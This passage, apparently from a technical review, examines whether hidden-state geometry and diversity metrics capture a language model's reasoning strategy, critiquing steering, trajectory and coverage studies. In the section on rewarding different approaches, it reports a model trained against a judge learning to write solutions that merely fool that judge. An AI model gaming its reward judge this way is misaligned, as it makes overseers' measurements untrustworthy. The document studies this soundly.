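The prototypes were only 8 to 22 degrees apart (cosines between 0.93 and 0.99). The nine projections for GSM8K are therefore almost the same vector, and their sum is close to nine times the projection onto the average direction. The extra accuracy could come from varying the strength of the push along that one direction from question to question, without any choice between strategies.

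Kayan and Zhang tried to rule out an effect of size by rescaling the prototypes to length 1, and accuracy did not change. The rescaling could not have changed it, because a prototype's length cancels out in the formula above. Doubling μ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the projection by 4. Kayan and Zhang report no results for random directions, and they did not sort the steered solutions by approach.

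The clusters seem to reflect what the questions are about. Kayan and Zhang showed three language models sample questions from each cluster and asked them to name it. GPT-4.5's names for the GSM8K clusters include "Financial Arithmetic Problems" and "Percentage and Fraction Problems". For BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks, its four names were rhyming choices, shape intersections, chess mate-in-one and time intervals, which match four of the five tasks that supplied the questions. The clusters for deduction, induction and abduction have the same dataset confound.

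### A direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for recall. Their direction is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups at the last token of the question. Adding it should favour reasoning, and subtracting it should favour recall. They chose the strength on validation questions and then measured accuracy before and after steering:

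| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall (direction subtracted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 41.1% → 48.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 43.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.4% → 25.0% |

The two groups benefited from pushes in opposite ways along the direction, which is some evidence that the direction matters. But Hong and colleagues report no tests with random directions, and a random direction might also raise accuracy if its strength were tuned the same way. They measured accuracy across the benchmarks, which cannot show whether the model switched from recalling an answer to working it out.

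The labels are also biased towards classing questions with numbers as reasoning. GPT-4o scored each MMLU-Pro question from 0 to 1, and questions above 0.5 counted as reasoning. Its instructions were to add 0.5 if the question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a question with numbers and one easy sum would score 0.8. Human scores correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.85), but the human scorers followed the same instructions. The direction could therefore partly separate questions with numbers from questions without them. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two groups, but examines whether it stays the same when a model is trained further.

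### The same steps in two proofs

*When2Think* (2026) divides a chain of thought into "thoughts", passages that each follow one line of argument or strategy, and divides each thought into steps. Even a probe that perfectly classified steps by kind would not identify the strategy, because two thoughts can contain the same kinds of step but take different approaches.

Take the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n². With n = 4, for instance, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Here are two proofs:

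| Kind of step | Proof by pairing | Proof by picture |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Write the sum forwards and backwards, and split the two rows into n pairs. | Split an n × n square of dots into n nested L-shaped layers. |
| Algebraic manipulation | Each pair adds up to (2k − 1) + (2n − 2k + 1) = 2n. | Layer k has k + (k − 1) = 2k − 1 dots. |
| Deduction | Twice the sum is n × 2n, so the sum is n². | The layers contain all n² dots, so the sum is n². |
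| Final answer | The sum is n². | The sum is n². |

Both proofs use the same kinds of step in the same order, but one rearranges a sum and the other counts dots in a square. They are different approaches by Lee and colleagues' definition because they set up the problem differently.

Suppose that hidden states depended only on the kind of step, with a vector of length 1 for each kind and all the vectors at right angles. Adding up the vectors for each proof gives the same total, so the cosine distance between the proofs is 0. Now suppose that the writer of the pairing proof also checks the case n = 4 by calculating 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 and 4² = 16. This adds two arithmetic steps, and the distance between the checked and unchecked versions is

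1 − 4 / (2 × √8) = 0.29

The checked proof uses the same approach as the unchecked proof, but it lies further from the unchecked proof than the proof by picture does. Real hidden states also reflect content, so words such as "pair" and "square" would separate the two approaches. But distance caused by vocabulary isn't evidence of different strategies either.

Checking seems to widen the spread in real models. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) compares short, direct solutions with ordinary chains of thought in several models, including Qwen3-4B. The steps of the direct solutions formed a compact core, and the steps of the ordinary chains scattered around it. Steps in which the model checked its work or turned to a different perspective lay apart from the direct steps. Both kinds of step can make the hidden states spread further, though only turning to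 a different perspective suggests a possible change of approach.

Jeong and colleagues' full scheme includes labels that come closer to describing a solution's approach, such as symmetry, invariance and reframing (for example, turning a geometry problem into coordinates). The main tests leave these labels out. Symmetry and invariance were rare in Qwen3-8B's solutions, with 113 and 46 steps, but reframing was more common than decomposition, with 390 steps compared to 285. That is enough to train a probe for reframing, although two solutions that both reframe a problem can turn it into different problems.

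## The path of hidden states and the length of the answer

A solution with extra checks is also longer, and length itself affects the geometry of hidden states. Zhang and colleagues plotted the dictionary vectors that were most active in answers of more than 8,000 tokens and found them widely dispersed, while the vectors most active in answers under 1,000 tokens lay close together. Length is an even bigger problem for researchers who follow the whole trajectory, because almost any measure of a path changes as the path gets longer.

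### Directness and curvature

Suppose a researcher records the hidden state at one layer at regular intervals while the model writes, giving h₀, h₁ and so on up to h_T. Three quantities describe the path:

path length L = ‖h₁ − h₀‖ + ‖h₂ − h₁‖ + … + ‖h_T − h_(T−1)‖

net displacement Δ = ‖h_T − h₀‖

directness D = Δ / L

Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has a path length of 7 km and a displacement of 5 km, so the directness is 5/7, or about 0.71. Directness is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that ends where it began.

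Curvature measures how sharply the path bends. For three consecutive states, it is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that passes through them, or 0 if they lie on a line. Curvature variability is the standard deviation of these values along the path. It is 0 for both a straight line and a perfect circle, because each has constant curvature.

The path of hidden states can become less direct just because the answer gets longer, so a winding path doesn't necessarily mean that the model tried one idea after another.

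### Why longer paths are less direct

In a random walk of T steps, where each step has length 1 and a random direction, the squared displacement is the sum of the squared step lengths, which is T, plus the dot products between different steps, which average to zero. The typical displacement is therefore √T, while the path length is T, so directness (displacement divided by path length) is about 1/√T. Directness falls from about 0.1 for 100 steps to 0.05 for 400, even though the walker moves in the same way throughout.

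Biologists met this problem when studying animal tracks. In *Random walk models in biology*, Codling, Plank and Benhamou (2008) discuss the same ratio under the name "straightness index". They warn that the ratio approaches zero as the number of steps grows, even for animals that tend to keep moving in their current direction, so tracks are hard to compare unless they have similar numbers of steps.

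Hidden states may not behave like a random walk. If they scattered independently around a fixed centre, the last state would be about as far from the first as from the one just before it. Directness would then fall as 1/T, to 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.0025 after 400.

Dividing by length does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of three models into 500-token segments, averaged the hidden states in each segment, and computed three scores. "Cumulative change" is the path length, "net change" is the displacement divided by the number of segments, and "aligned change" is the average cosine between each step and the overall displacement. Correct answers tended to have less cumulative change and more net and aligned change, and the scores separated correct from incorrect answers with average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74.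 Vilas and colleagues concluded that successful reasoning moves more directly towards its end.

Random walks would show the same pattern if the correct answers were shorter. A random walk's displacement grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so dividing it by the number of segments gives a score that falls with length. Aligned change also falls, since it equals directness when all the steps have the same length.

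Vilas and colleagues found that choosing the shortest of five answers was 1.4 points less accurate on average than taking a majority vote. But that test compares answers to the same question. Across questions, harder ones tend to get answers that are longer and more often wrong, so length could still account for much of the AUROC.

### Difficulty and directness after correction

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They paired each of six reasoning-trained models with an ordinary model from the same family, using one ordinary model in two pairs. Each model attempted 1,500 problems, 500 each in competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). The researchers recorded hidden states every ten tokens at five layers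 and analysed only the text before the final answer.

They estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. Their formula gives a model of ability θ a chance of solving a problem of difficulty b equal to

1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The chance of solving a problem is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is 2 higher. The difficulty estimates correlated moderately (0.42 to 0.56) with existing measures, such as the problems' ratings on the contest site Codeforces.

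For each model and layer, they then fitted

D = β₀ + β₁ log N + ε

where N is the number of tokens and ε is the part of directness that log length does not predict. Like Sahoo and colleagues when they regressed out the benchmark, they continued the analysis with what was left. On code, the median rank correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models changed from −0.73 before the correction to +0.41 after it. The corrected medians were:

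| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Code | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

On harder programming problems, the reasoning models' paths were more direct than their length would predict, while the ordinary models showed almost no such trend. The reasoning models' paths also bent more evenly on harder problems (the medians for curvature variability were −0.52 for the reasoning models and −0.02 for the ordinary ones). On satisfiability problems the two groups were almost the same, so the link between difficulty and directness does not depend on training a model to reason. In the reasoning models, the correlation between difficulty and directness on code came mostly from correct solutions (+0.40, compared with +0.10 for incorrect ones).

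These numbers depend on how directness is corrected for length. Random walks of 100, 400 and 1,600 steps have a directness of about 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. These values differ from a straight line fitted against log length by +0.004, −0.008 and +0.004, so the longest walk appears more direct than expected, even though all three follow the same random process. If the hard problems mostly had the longest answers, this misfit could look like an effect of difficulty.

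Gjølbye and colleagues checked for this and found that corrected directness still varied little with length. They also tried three other corrections. Using 1/√N instead of log N gave results very similar to the main ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But the correlation was −0.003 when they regressed the logarithm of directness on log N, which allows for any power law, and −0.62 when they compared problems within bins of similar length.

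They report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on code survives all four corrections, though its size varies. If the agreement figures cover the code models, the two groups can't be completely separated under every correction. Complete separation under both the main correction and binning would give an agreement of at least 0.5, and the reported figure is lower. They call curvature variability more stable, but its median for the reasoning models on code ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four corrections. The change of sign is good evidence that raw directness is misleading, but how strongly difficulty affects the corrected path remains uncertain.

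### Is the model reacting to a difficulty it can already read?

Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether reasoning models' hidden states move differently on hard problems because the models recognise the difficulty more clearly before they start. They trained linear probes to predict difficulty from the hidden state at the last prompt token. On code, the reasoning models had no consistent advantage. The difference in probe performance was close to zero and changed sign from pair to pair, while the difference in corrected directness favoured the reasoning model in all six pairs.

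Probes on hidden states from the written reasoning explained the gap even less, since on code they predicted difficulty better in the ordinary models. In the reasoning models, they explained at most 22% to 37% of the variance in difficulty, well above the 4% explained by surface features of the prompt such as word count. The hidden states therefore contain information about difficulty, but it does not account for the directness.

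The researchers next removed the probe's direction from the recorded paths of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the correlation hardly changed. This was almost certain in advance because the model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions. If the movement were spread evenly over them, removing one would reduce the squared distances by only 0.03%.

Steering, which pushes hidden states along the probe's direction during reasoning, was a better test. The correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, with no steady trend as the push grew stronger. Random pushes of the same size gave 0.26 to 0.43. Steering did not provide a way to control the path, so the experiment could not show whether a different path would lead to a different approach.

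### Strategy shifts in the written reasoning

The text of the code solutions provides the most direct link to strategy. Three small language models labelled every sentence by majority vote. A sentence counted as a strategy shift if it explicitly abandoned or replaced the solution's current approach. Agreement between the three models was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their labels differed most on whether a sentence changed the approach or only corrected an error, which is the distinction that matters most here.

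Gjølbye and colleagues then estimated how much of the association between difficulty and corrected directness runs through the rate of strategy shifts. They multiplied the association of difficulty with shifts by that of shifts with directness, and divided by the total. They did the same for sentences that express doubt:

| Reasoning model | Share through strategy shifts | Share through doubt |
|---|---|---|
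| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82% | 98% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 71% | 91% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 145% | 141% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 135% | 127% |
| QwQ-32B | 28% | 12% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 30% | −6% |

A share can exceed 100% if the rest of the association has the opposite sign. With a total association of 0.40 and an association through shifts of 0.58, the remainder is −0.18 and the share is 145%. The shares also need not add up to 100%. In the first row they add up to 180%, presumably because doubt and changes of approach tend to occur in the same solutions.

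The confidence intervals for strategy shifts excluded zero only in the four R1-Distill models. All four learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1, so the pattern may partly reflect how that model writes. In Phi-4-Reasoning, checking results accounted for the largest share (85%).

These are correlations between two measurements of the same text. A sentence that introduces a new approach changes the hidden states because the model processes its words, whether or not the computation behind the solution changes. Both measurements also vary with the problem, and some problems may lead to more changes of approach and straighter paths for unrelated reasons.

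Comparing passages within a solution avoids the second difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues divided the solutions into 100-token windows and compared windows with many strategy shifts to windows with few. The difference in directness was statistically significant in five of seven models, but small. The timing is also evidence against a close link. On code, the corrected correlation was already near its full value in the first tenth of the reasoning, while strategy shifts occurred throughout, so later shifts cannot be necessary to produce it.

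### When the approach determines the length

A model's approach can determine how much it writes, so length is not always a nuisance to correct for. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, with the usual words replaced by unrelated ones. For example, "pick up" became "attack", and the model had to work out from the rules what attacking a block meant. With most of the 15 sets of replacement words, successful solutions took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

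In one set, which used random strings instead of words, the model recognised the familiar blocks puzzle, translated the strings back into ordinary actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Here the difference in approach caused the difference in length.

Suppose a researcher pooled solutions of both kinds, one kind 2,000 tokens long with an average directness of 0.08 and the other 16,000 tokens long with an average directness of 0.03. A regression on log length would fit both averages exactly, so the corrected directness would show no difference between the two approaches. The uncorrected averages would not establish a difference in approach either. In a random walk, eight times as many steps would reduce a directness of 0.08 to 0.028, so length alone would produce about the same gap.

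Other controls avoid the regression, though researchers have mostly used them to study correctness:

- *Equal windows.* *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) uses only the first 64 tokens of each answer and still predicts correctness with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. But most of its 86 questions had answers that were all right or all wrong, so the predictor may mainly recognise which questions the model can solve.
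- *Matched progress.* *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compares solutions to the same question at the same relative stage, such as halfway through. This removes differences between questions as well as differences in total length.
- *Single steps.* Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, measured the distance between hidden states at consecutive written steps, which does not add up over a longer solution. Correct and incorrect solutions moved about equally far from the first step to the second, but correct ones moved further from the last step to the final answer (115 compared with 102). The last step may still be the third in one solution and the eighth in another, so this control is only partial.
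- *Randomised paths.* In a study of immune cells, *ROCK regulates the intermittent mode of interstitial T cell migration*, the researchers compared each cell's displacement with that of 100 artificial tracks whose steps had the same lengths but random directions. Reordering the original steps would not be enough, because the same vectors have the same sum in any order.

None of these controls can separate the effect of strategy from the effect of length if one approach always takes longer than another. A researcher needs some solutions that use different approaches at similar lengths, and others that use the same approach at different lengths.

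### Hidden states that move as the model learns the puzzle

Even within one solution, hidden states can spread over time without a change of strategy. In the block puzzles, Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked the hidden states for each renamed action as QwQ-32B reasoned, and subtracted the average over all the actions. The resulting states for different words for the same action grew more similar until around 7,000 tokens, when the similarity levelled off. The model seems to have gradually replaced each word's usual meaning with its role in the puzzle.

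This happened while the model was still examining the actions one at a time. It began to combine them into plans at about the point where the similarity levelled off, so a change in activity may explain why the drift slowed, but not why it began. QwQ's base model, which had no training in long reasoning, showed nearly the same drift when it only read QwQ's solutions. Reading enough text about the puzzle is therefore enough to produce the drift, even if the model doesn't choose a method of its own.

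The drift also helps the model solve the puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues took the actions' hidden states from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the same actions' states early in new attempts. From layer 20 onwards, this raised accuracy more than random vectors did, and states averaged over many sets of names worked best. The average gain was modest, but accuracy rose by about 10 points for some sets of names. Random vectors also helped in the early layers, perhaps by disrupting the misleading everyday meanings of the actions' names. The refined states seem to represent the actions better, which could make the same approach more successful, but Kharlapenko and colleagues did not test whether mixing them in changed the approach.

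Hidden states also change as a model progresses through a solution. In the Llama 3.1 8B models that Sun and colleagues studied, a linear probe could identify the end of the prompt, just before the first step, with more than 99% accuracy at every layer. It could also distinguish later steps by their number, especially in deeper layers. This is partly why a difference in pace between two solutions adds to the distance between their hidden states.

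Drift can change what a probe's output means, too. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracks directions associated with properties such as factuality. It finds that a statement the model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can later be represented as non-factual, while the representation of information unrelated to the conversation mostly stays the same. If a probe's output changes halfway through a long solution, the model may have changed its strategy, or the preceding text may have changed how the model represents the same information.

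## Several correct solutions to one problem, judged by people

Finished solutions to one problem are easier to compare than hidden-state paths that drift while the model writes, because people can read the solutions and decide whether they take the same approach. Lee and colleagues started from such judgements and checked whether the distances between solutions matched them.

Many problems have only one sensible approach (in tools, set-up and viewpoint), so the team first searched for problems that have several. GPT-5.2 proposed four plans for each problem. The team kept a plan if Qwen3-4B reached the right answer with it at least once in eight attempts, and kept the problem if GPT-5.2 judged at least three of the remaining plans to be distinct. Of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, 2,469 (33%) passed. In the harder OlympiadBench, 49% of the problems passed, but in GSM8K only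 9 of 1,319 did (0.7%). Part of that difference may come from another filter, which dropped problems with short solutions.

The team then showed 80 pairs of correct solutions to 17 graduate students, who decided whether the two solutions in a pair used the same approach. The researchers themselves labeled half of the pairs as using the same approach. The students who judged a pair all agreed in 64 cases (80%). Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so even readers with a written definition often disagree about what makes an approach different.

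Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label solutions in bulk by sorting them into groups. The model agreed with the annotators on 85% of the pairs, and on 96.9% of the 64 pairs where the annotators were unanimous. Guessing would score about 50%. In early trials, the model separated solutions that differed only in notation or in an extra check, so in the final prompt Lee and colleagues told it to merge solutions when the difference is unclear. It therefore probably undercounts approaches.

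### Shared set-up and changed wording

The distance between two solutions' texts may not reflect whether their approaches differ. Solutions with different approaches often share most of their set-up, which makes their texts more similar. Text distance can also be large between solutions that take the same approach but use different words.

One of the team's published examples shows both effects. In a triangle with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, the line CD bisects the angle at C and meets AB at D, and the task is to find its length. Qwen3-8B-Base wrote these three solutions, among others, and all of them reach 4√10:

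| Solution | Set-up | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| A | Checks that the triangle has a right angle, then finds AD = 5 and DB = 4 | A formula for the length of an angle bisector |
| B | Checks that the triangle has a right angle, then finds AD = 5 and DB = 4 | Stewart's theorem, which relates CD to the sides |
| C | Restates the problem as a list, then finds AD = 5 and DB = 4 | A formula for the length of an angle bisector |

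A and C use the same tool for the last step, but A reads more like B.

Suppose each solution contains 100 different pairs of neighbouring words, 80 of them in the set-up. A common measure of the distance between two solutions is 1 minus the fraction of all their different word pairs that appear in both. If A and B share only their set-up, their distance is 1 − 80/120 = 0.33. If C has the same last step as A but only half of its set-up word for word, the distance between A and C is 1 − 60/140 = 0.57, which is larger even though A and C use the same approach.

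The right angle is at B, so Pythagoras' theorem gives CD² = 12² + 4² = 160 directly. None of the six solutions that Lee and colleagues printed uses this simpler approach. Several include the fact that the triangle has a right angle but don't use it.

### Ranking sets by their number of approaches

Lee and colleagues tested five measures of diversity: cosine distance between text embeddings, two measures of shared word sequences, the share of distinct equations, and a measure that compares solutions step by step. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the last of these. A language model summarises each solution as a list of steps, and the score is the average distance from each step in one solution to the closest step in the other. If two solutions share four of their five steps, those four distances are zero, so the score is only a fifth of the remaining step's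 distance, even if that step is completely different.

For each problem, the team sampled 32 solutions from a model, kept the correct ones and had the judge group them by approach. They then built pairs of sets of the same size, where one set covered one more approach than the other. A good measure should give the set with more approaches a higher score.

The measures were reasonably good at distinguishing sets of solutions with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four. Changing the embedding model did not alter this pattern, which also appeared on OlympiadBench. The harder comparisons used fewer problems. For sets of four solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base, 178 problems were suitable for comparing one approach with two, and 58 for three with four.

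Some of this decline follows from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs, and the number of pairs that mix approaches changes less and less:

| Approaches compared | Mixed pairs in the set with fewer approaches | Mixed pairs in the set with more approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A noisy measure that averages over pairs would do worse further down the table even if it separated individual pairs equally well throughout, though a perfect measure would still rank every comparison correctly. The decline therefore shows that the signal is too weak, compared with the noise from wording, for the measures to count approaches. They may still respond to approach when a set contains several.

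The team also tested the distances on single pairs of solutions, where this problem does not arise. Cosine distance was the weakest measure for all three models, and simple overlap of neighbouring words was the best for two of them. The step-by-step measure did no better than word overlap, even though it uses a language model.

The main caveat is that none of these distances uses the hidden states of the models that solved the problems, so the result applies to how those states are arranged only by analogy. The analogy has some support, since Jeong and colleagues found that the words of a step alone predict what kind of step it is almost as well as hidden states do. But a solver's hidden states might also contain a plan that a text embedding misses.

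Researchers could test this by running the labelled solutions through the solver and comparing distances between solutions that use the same approach with distances between solutions that use different ones. They could also use the labels from *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 217 families of strategies for 80 competition problems. Two AI systems labelled the strategies in models' solutions, and people settled disagreements.

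### Approach coverage

To compare models, Lee and colleagues use approach coverage, the expected number of distinct approaches among N correct solutions. Suppose a model has produced M correct solutions to a problem, with nᵢ of them in approach i. Then

coverage = Σ [1 − C(M − nᵢ, N) / C(M, N)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that a random sample of N solutions misses approach i altogether. The team used N = 16 and sampled 64 solutions per problem. With 64 correct solutions divided between two approaches, the formula gives:

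| Solutions in each approach | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 2.00 |
| 60 and 4 | 1.69 |
| 63 and 1 | 1.25 |

Coverage can therefore fall because an approach has become rarer, even if the model has not lost it.

Wider coverage has practical value. The team gave three models plans for different approaches and compared sets of 16 solutions that followed either one plan or four:

| Model | Majority vote correct, one plan | Majority vote correct, four plans | At least one correct, one plan | At least one correct, four plans |
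|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 64.9% | 81.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 57.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 71.6% | 83.9% | 89.2% |

Part of this gain arises because a model that can't carry out one plan may succeed with another. When GPT-4o-mini had to invent its own plans, the gain in majority voting shrank to 2.4 points. In a separate experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B to write three different approaches in one response. Compared with training it to write one approach in three formats, this raised accuracy by 11.7 points on problems where the model could carry out the alternatives. On 30 problems whose alternatives it couldn't carry out, the gain was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

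### Training for diverse text

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's solutions more alike, and several groups have tried to prevent this by adding a reward for diversity. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, introduced one such method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a small separate encoder turns each response into a vector of length 1. If L is the table of dot products between these vectors, the reward for diversity is proportional to

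log det(L + I)

The reward is a determinant with the same form as Khanh and colleagues' volume score, but it uses embeddings of the finished text, while other training methods reward spread in the model's hidden states. Chen and colleagues began with log det(L), which falls towards minus infinity when two responses are nearly identical, and added the identity matrix to L to keep training stable. Because all the vectors have length 1, the model cannot raise the score by making them longer.

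The determinant discourages tight clusters. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit, it named Tokyo 97 times out of 100 after ordinary training. A reward for average distance produced four cities, two of which made up 85 of the answers, while the determinant produced eleven cities.

For solutions to a mathematics problem, however, a reward that discourages clusters can favour rewording over new approaches. For example, if the vectors of four solutions form two identical pairs at right angles, the determinant is 9. If the model then gives one solution a new approach but keeps the set-up, and its cosine with the other solution in its pair drops to 0.95, the determinant rises to 9.29. If the model instead keeps the approach but rewords the solution, and the cosine drops to 0.9, the determinant rises to 9.57.

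Chen and colleagues saw a cruder version of this problem. When they rewarded only correct answers and diversity, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, so they switched to a reward model that scores the quality of the whole response. On GSM8K, DQO then raised the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, but slightly lowered accuracy on a single attempt. New approaches are unlikely to explain much of that gain, because so few GSM8K problems passed Lee and colleagues' filter.

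*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, which rewards a correct solution for differing from the others in its group. One version compares short sequences of words. The other measures the share of a solution's formulas that no other solution contains. Taken literally, the second version would reward a change of letter, as in the triangle problem, where one solution writes 5x + 4x = 9 and another writes 5k + 4k = 9. Hu and colleagues gave the bonus only to correct solutions, because rewarding incorrect ones too made the model write ever longer responses and lowered its accuracy.

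The DIVER paper argues that the gains are more than superficial, since a language model ranked DIVER's solutions best in 76.4% of cases. But that model judged completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, and did not count the approaches used.

Lee and colleagues did count them. They trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH for 100 steps and measured coverage on up to 150 problems. For the 7B model, coverage fell from 1.956 before training to 1.761 after ordinary RLVR and 1.508 after DQO. For the 3B model they also repeated the training three times and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the original runs:

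| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Coverage, original run | Mean of three runs | Original run, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | | 2.129 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 1.786 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 |
| DQO | 1.853 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.519 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.884 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 |

Every kind of training reduced coverage, by at least four times the variation between runs. None of the rewards for diversity clearly preserved more coverage than ordinary RLVR did, and DQO's small advantage in the original run disappeared in the repeated runs. The repeated runs used only the 3B model, so DQO's larger drop in the 7B model is less certain.

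These figures describe fairly easy problems, because the team kept a problem only if every version of the 3B model, including the untrained one, produced at least 16 correct solutions. Training could still have added approaches on problems that the model could not solve before.

Meanwhile, DIVER's own measures went up. Between steps 25 and 100, its solutions became more varied in wording, and 80.6% of that increase came from pairs of solutions with the same approach. This percentage depends on how common such pairs are. If 80% of all pairs shared an approach and every pair moved apart equally, 80% of the increase would come from them. Still, if the model had spread its solutions over more approaches, much of the increase would have come from a growing share of pairs with different approaches, but at most about a fifth of it could have come from this source. Equations likewise became more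 varied within sets that used one approach but changed little in sets that mixed two.

### Rewarding different approaches directly

A judge that groups solutions by approach is a possible alternative to text distance, which may be a poor training target. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, as such a judge during training. In one version, each correct solution in a group of n earns a bonus of 1/√n, so the group earns √n. Eight correct solutions earn 2.83 if the judge puts them all in one group, 4 if it divides them equally between two, and 8 if it puts each in its own group. The model being trained can therefore earn more either by using new approaches or by writing solutions that this particular judge tends to separate.

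The team then measured coverage with both the training judge and GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Coverage, GPT-5.2 | Coverage, training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 1.786 | 1.702 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 |
| Smoothed version of 1/√n | 1.499 | 1.786 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 |

With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 found more approaches than the training judge before training and after ordinary RLVR, but fewer after training with each of the three versions of the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that are different only according to the judge used for its reward.

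The deception was limited, since the training judge's count ended up close to its value after ordinary RLVR. More strikingly, by the independent count, the model ended up with fewer approaches when training rewarded them than when it didn't. The team tested this on only one model size.

### Wrong answers widen the spread

Lee and colleagues measured coverage among correct solutions only. Researchers who measure spread over everything a model writes face another confound, because wrong answers can differ from one another in many more ways than right ones. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, collected up to 32 responses from each of eight models to about 1,000 of the hardest problems in the DeepMath dataset. They embedded the responses with a separate text model, BGE-M3, and computed the typical distance of a response from the average response to the same question:

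| Base model | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.30 | 0.36 |

In the instruction-tuned versions, correct and incorrect responses were about equally spread. The base models' responses were also more spread out overall, at 0.56 for Nemotron compared with 0.32 after instruction tuning. Choraria and colleagues treat spread as a sign of how a model divides its attempts among different approaches, but they did not label any approaches. In a base model, a wide spread may partly mean that the model fails in many ways.

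The gap between correct and incorrect responses may be smaller than measured. The average of a small set lies closer to its members than the true centre does, which shrinks the measured distance by a factor of about √(1 − 1/n) for n responses, or 0.71 for two responses and 0.98 for thirty. If the correct sets typically had two members and the incorrect ones thirty, set size alone would produce a correct-to-incorrect ratio of 0.72, which is also the ratio of Nemotron's two figures, 0.41 and 0.57. This is an extreme case, but Choraria and colleagues accepted any set with at least two responses and didn't correct for size. They also averaged over whichever questions had enough responses of each kind, so the correct and incorrect figures come partly from different questions.

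### Labelled algorithms in code

Programs offer a stricter test than mathematical prose, because software can check whether they work and many algorithms have established names. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) collects 7,623 programming problems, each with two human-written C++ solutions that appeared to use different algorithms. A language model labelled every solution with one or more of 13 general paradigms, 64 techniques and 22 data structures.

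People did not supply these labels, because they find long programs hard to compare. Jangra and Muresan cite *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, by Lee, Chon and colleagues, in which the kappa for human agreement fell from 0.58 to 0.25 once two programs differed by more than 500 edits. The average pair in DivAlgo's source data differs by at least 1,800 edits. Language models' judgments can also conflict. Several models had chosen the pairs for using different algorithms, yet the two solutions received identical labels in 675 pairs (9%).

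Jangra and Muresan tested how well embeddings detect when two solutions use different algorithms, taking the majority verdict of six language models on 700 pairs as the standard. An embedding model designed for code reached an AUROC of 0.686, and training it on 14,195 labelled pairs raised this only to 0.727. They then used the improved embeddings to compare the diversity of solutions from people and from 24 models. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which resembles effective rank but uses squared singular values. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and the most diverse model scored 4.84 with 50 attempts per problem.

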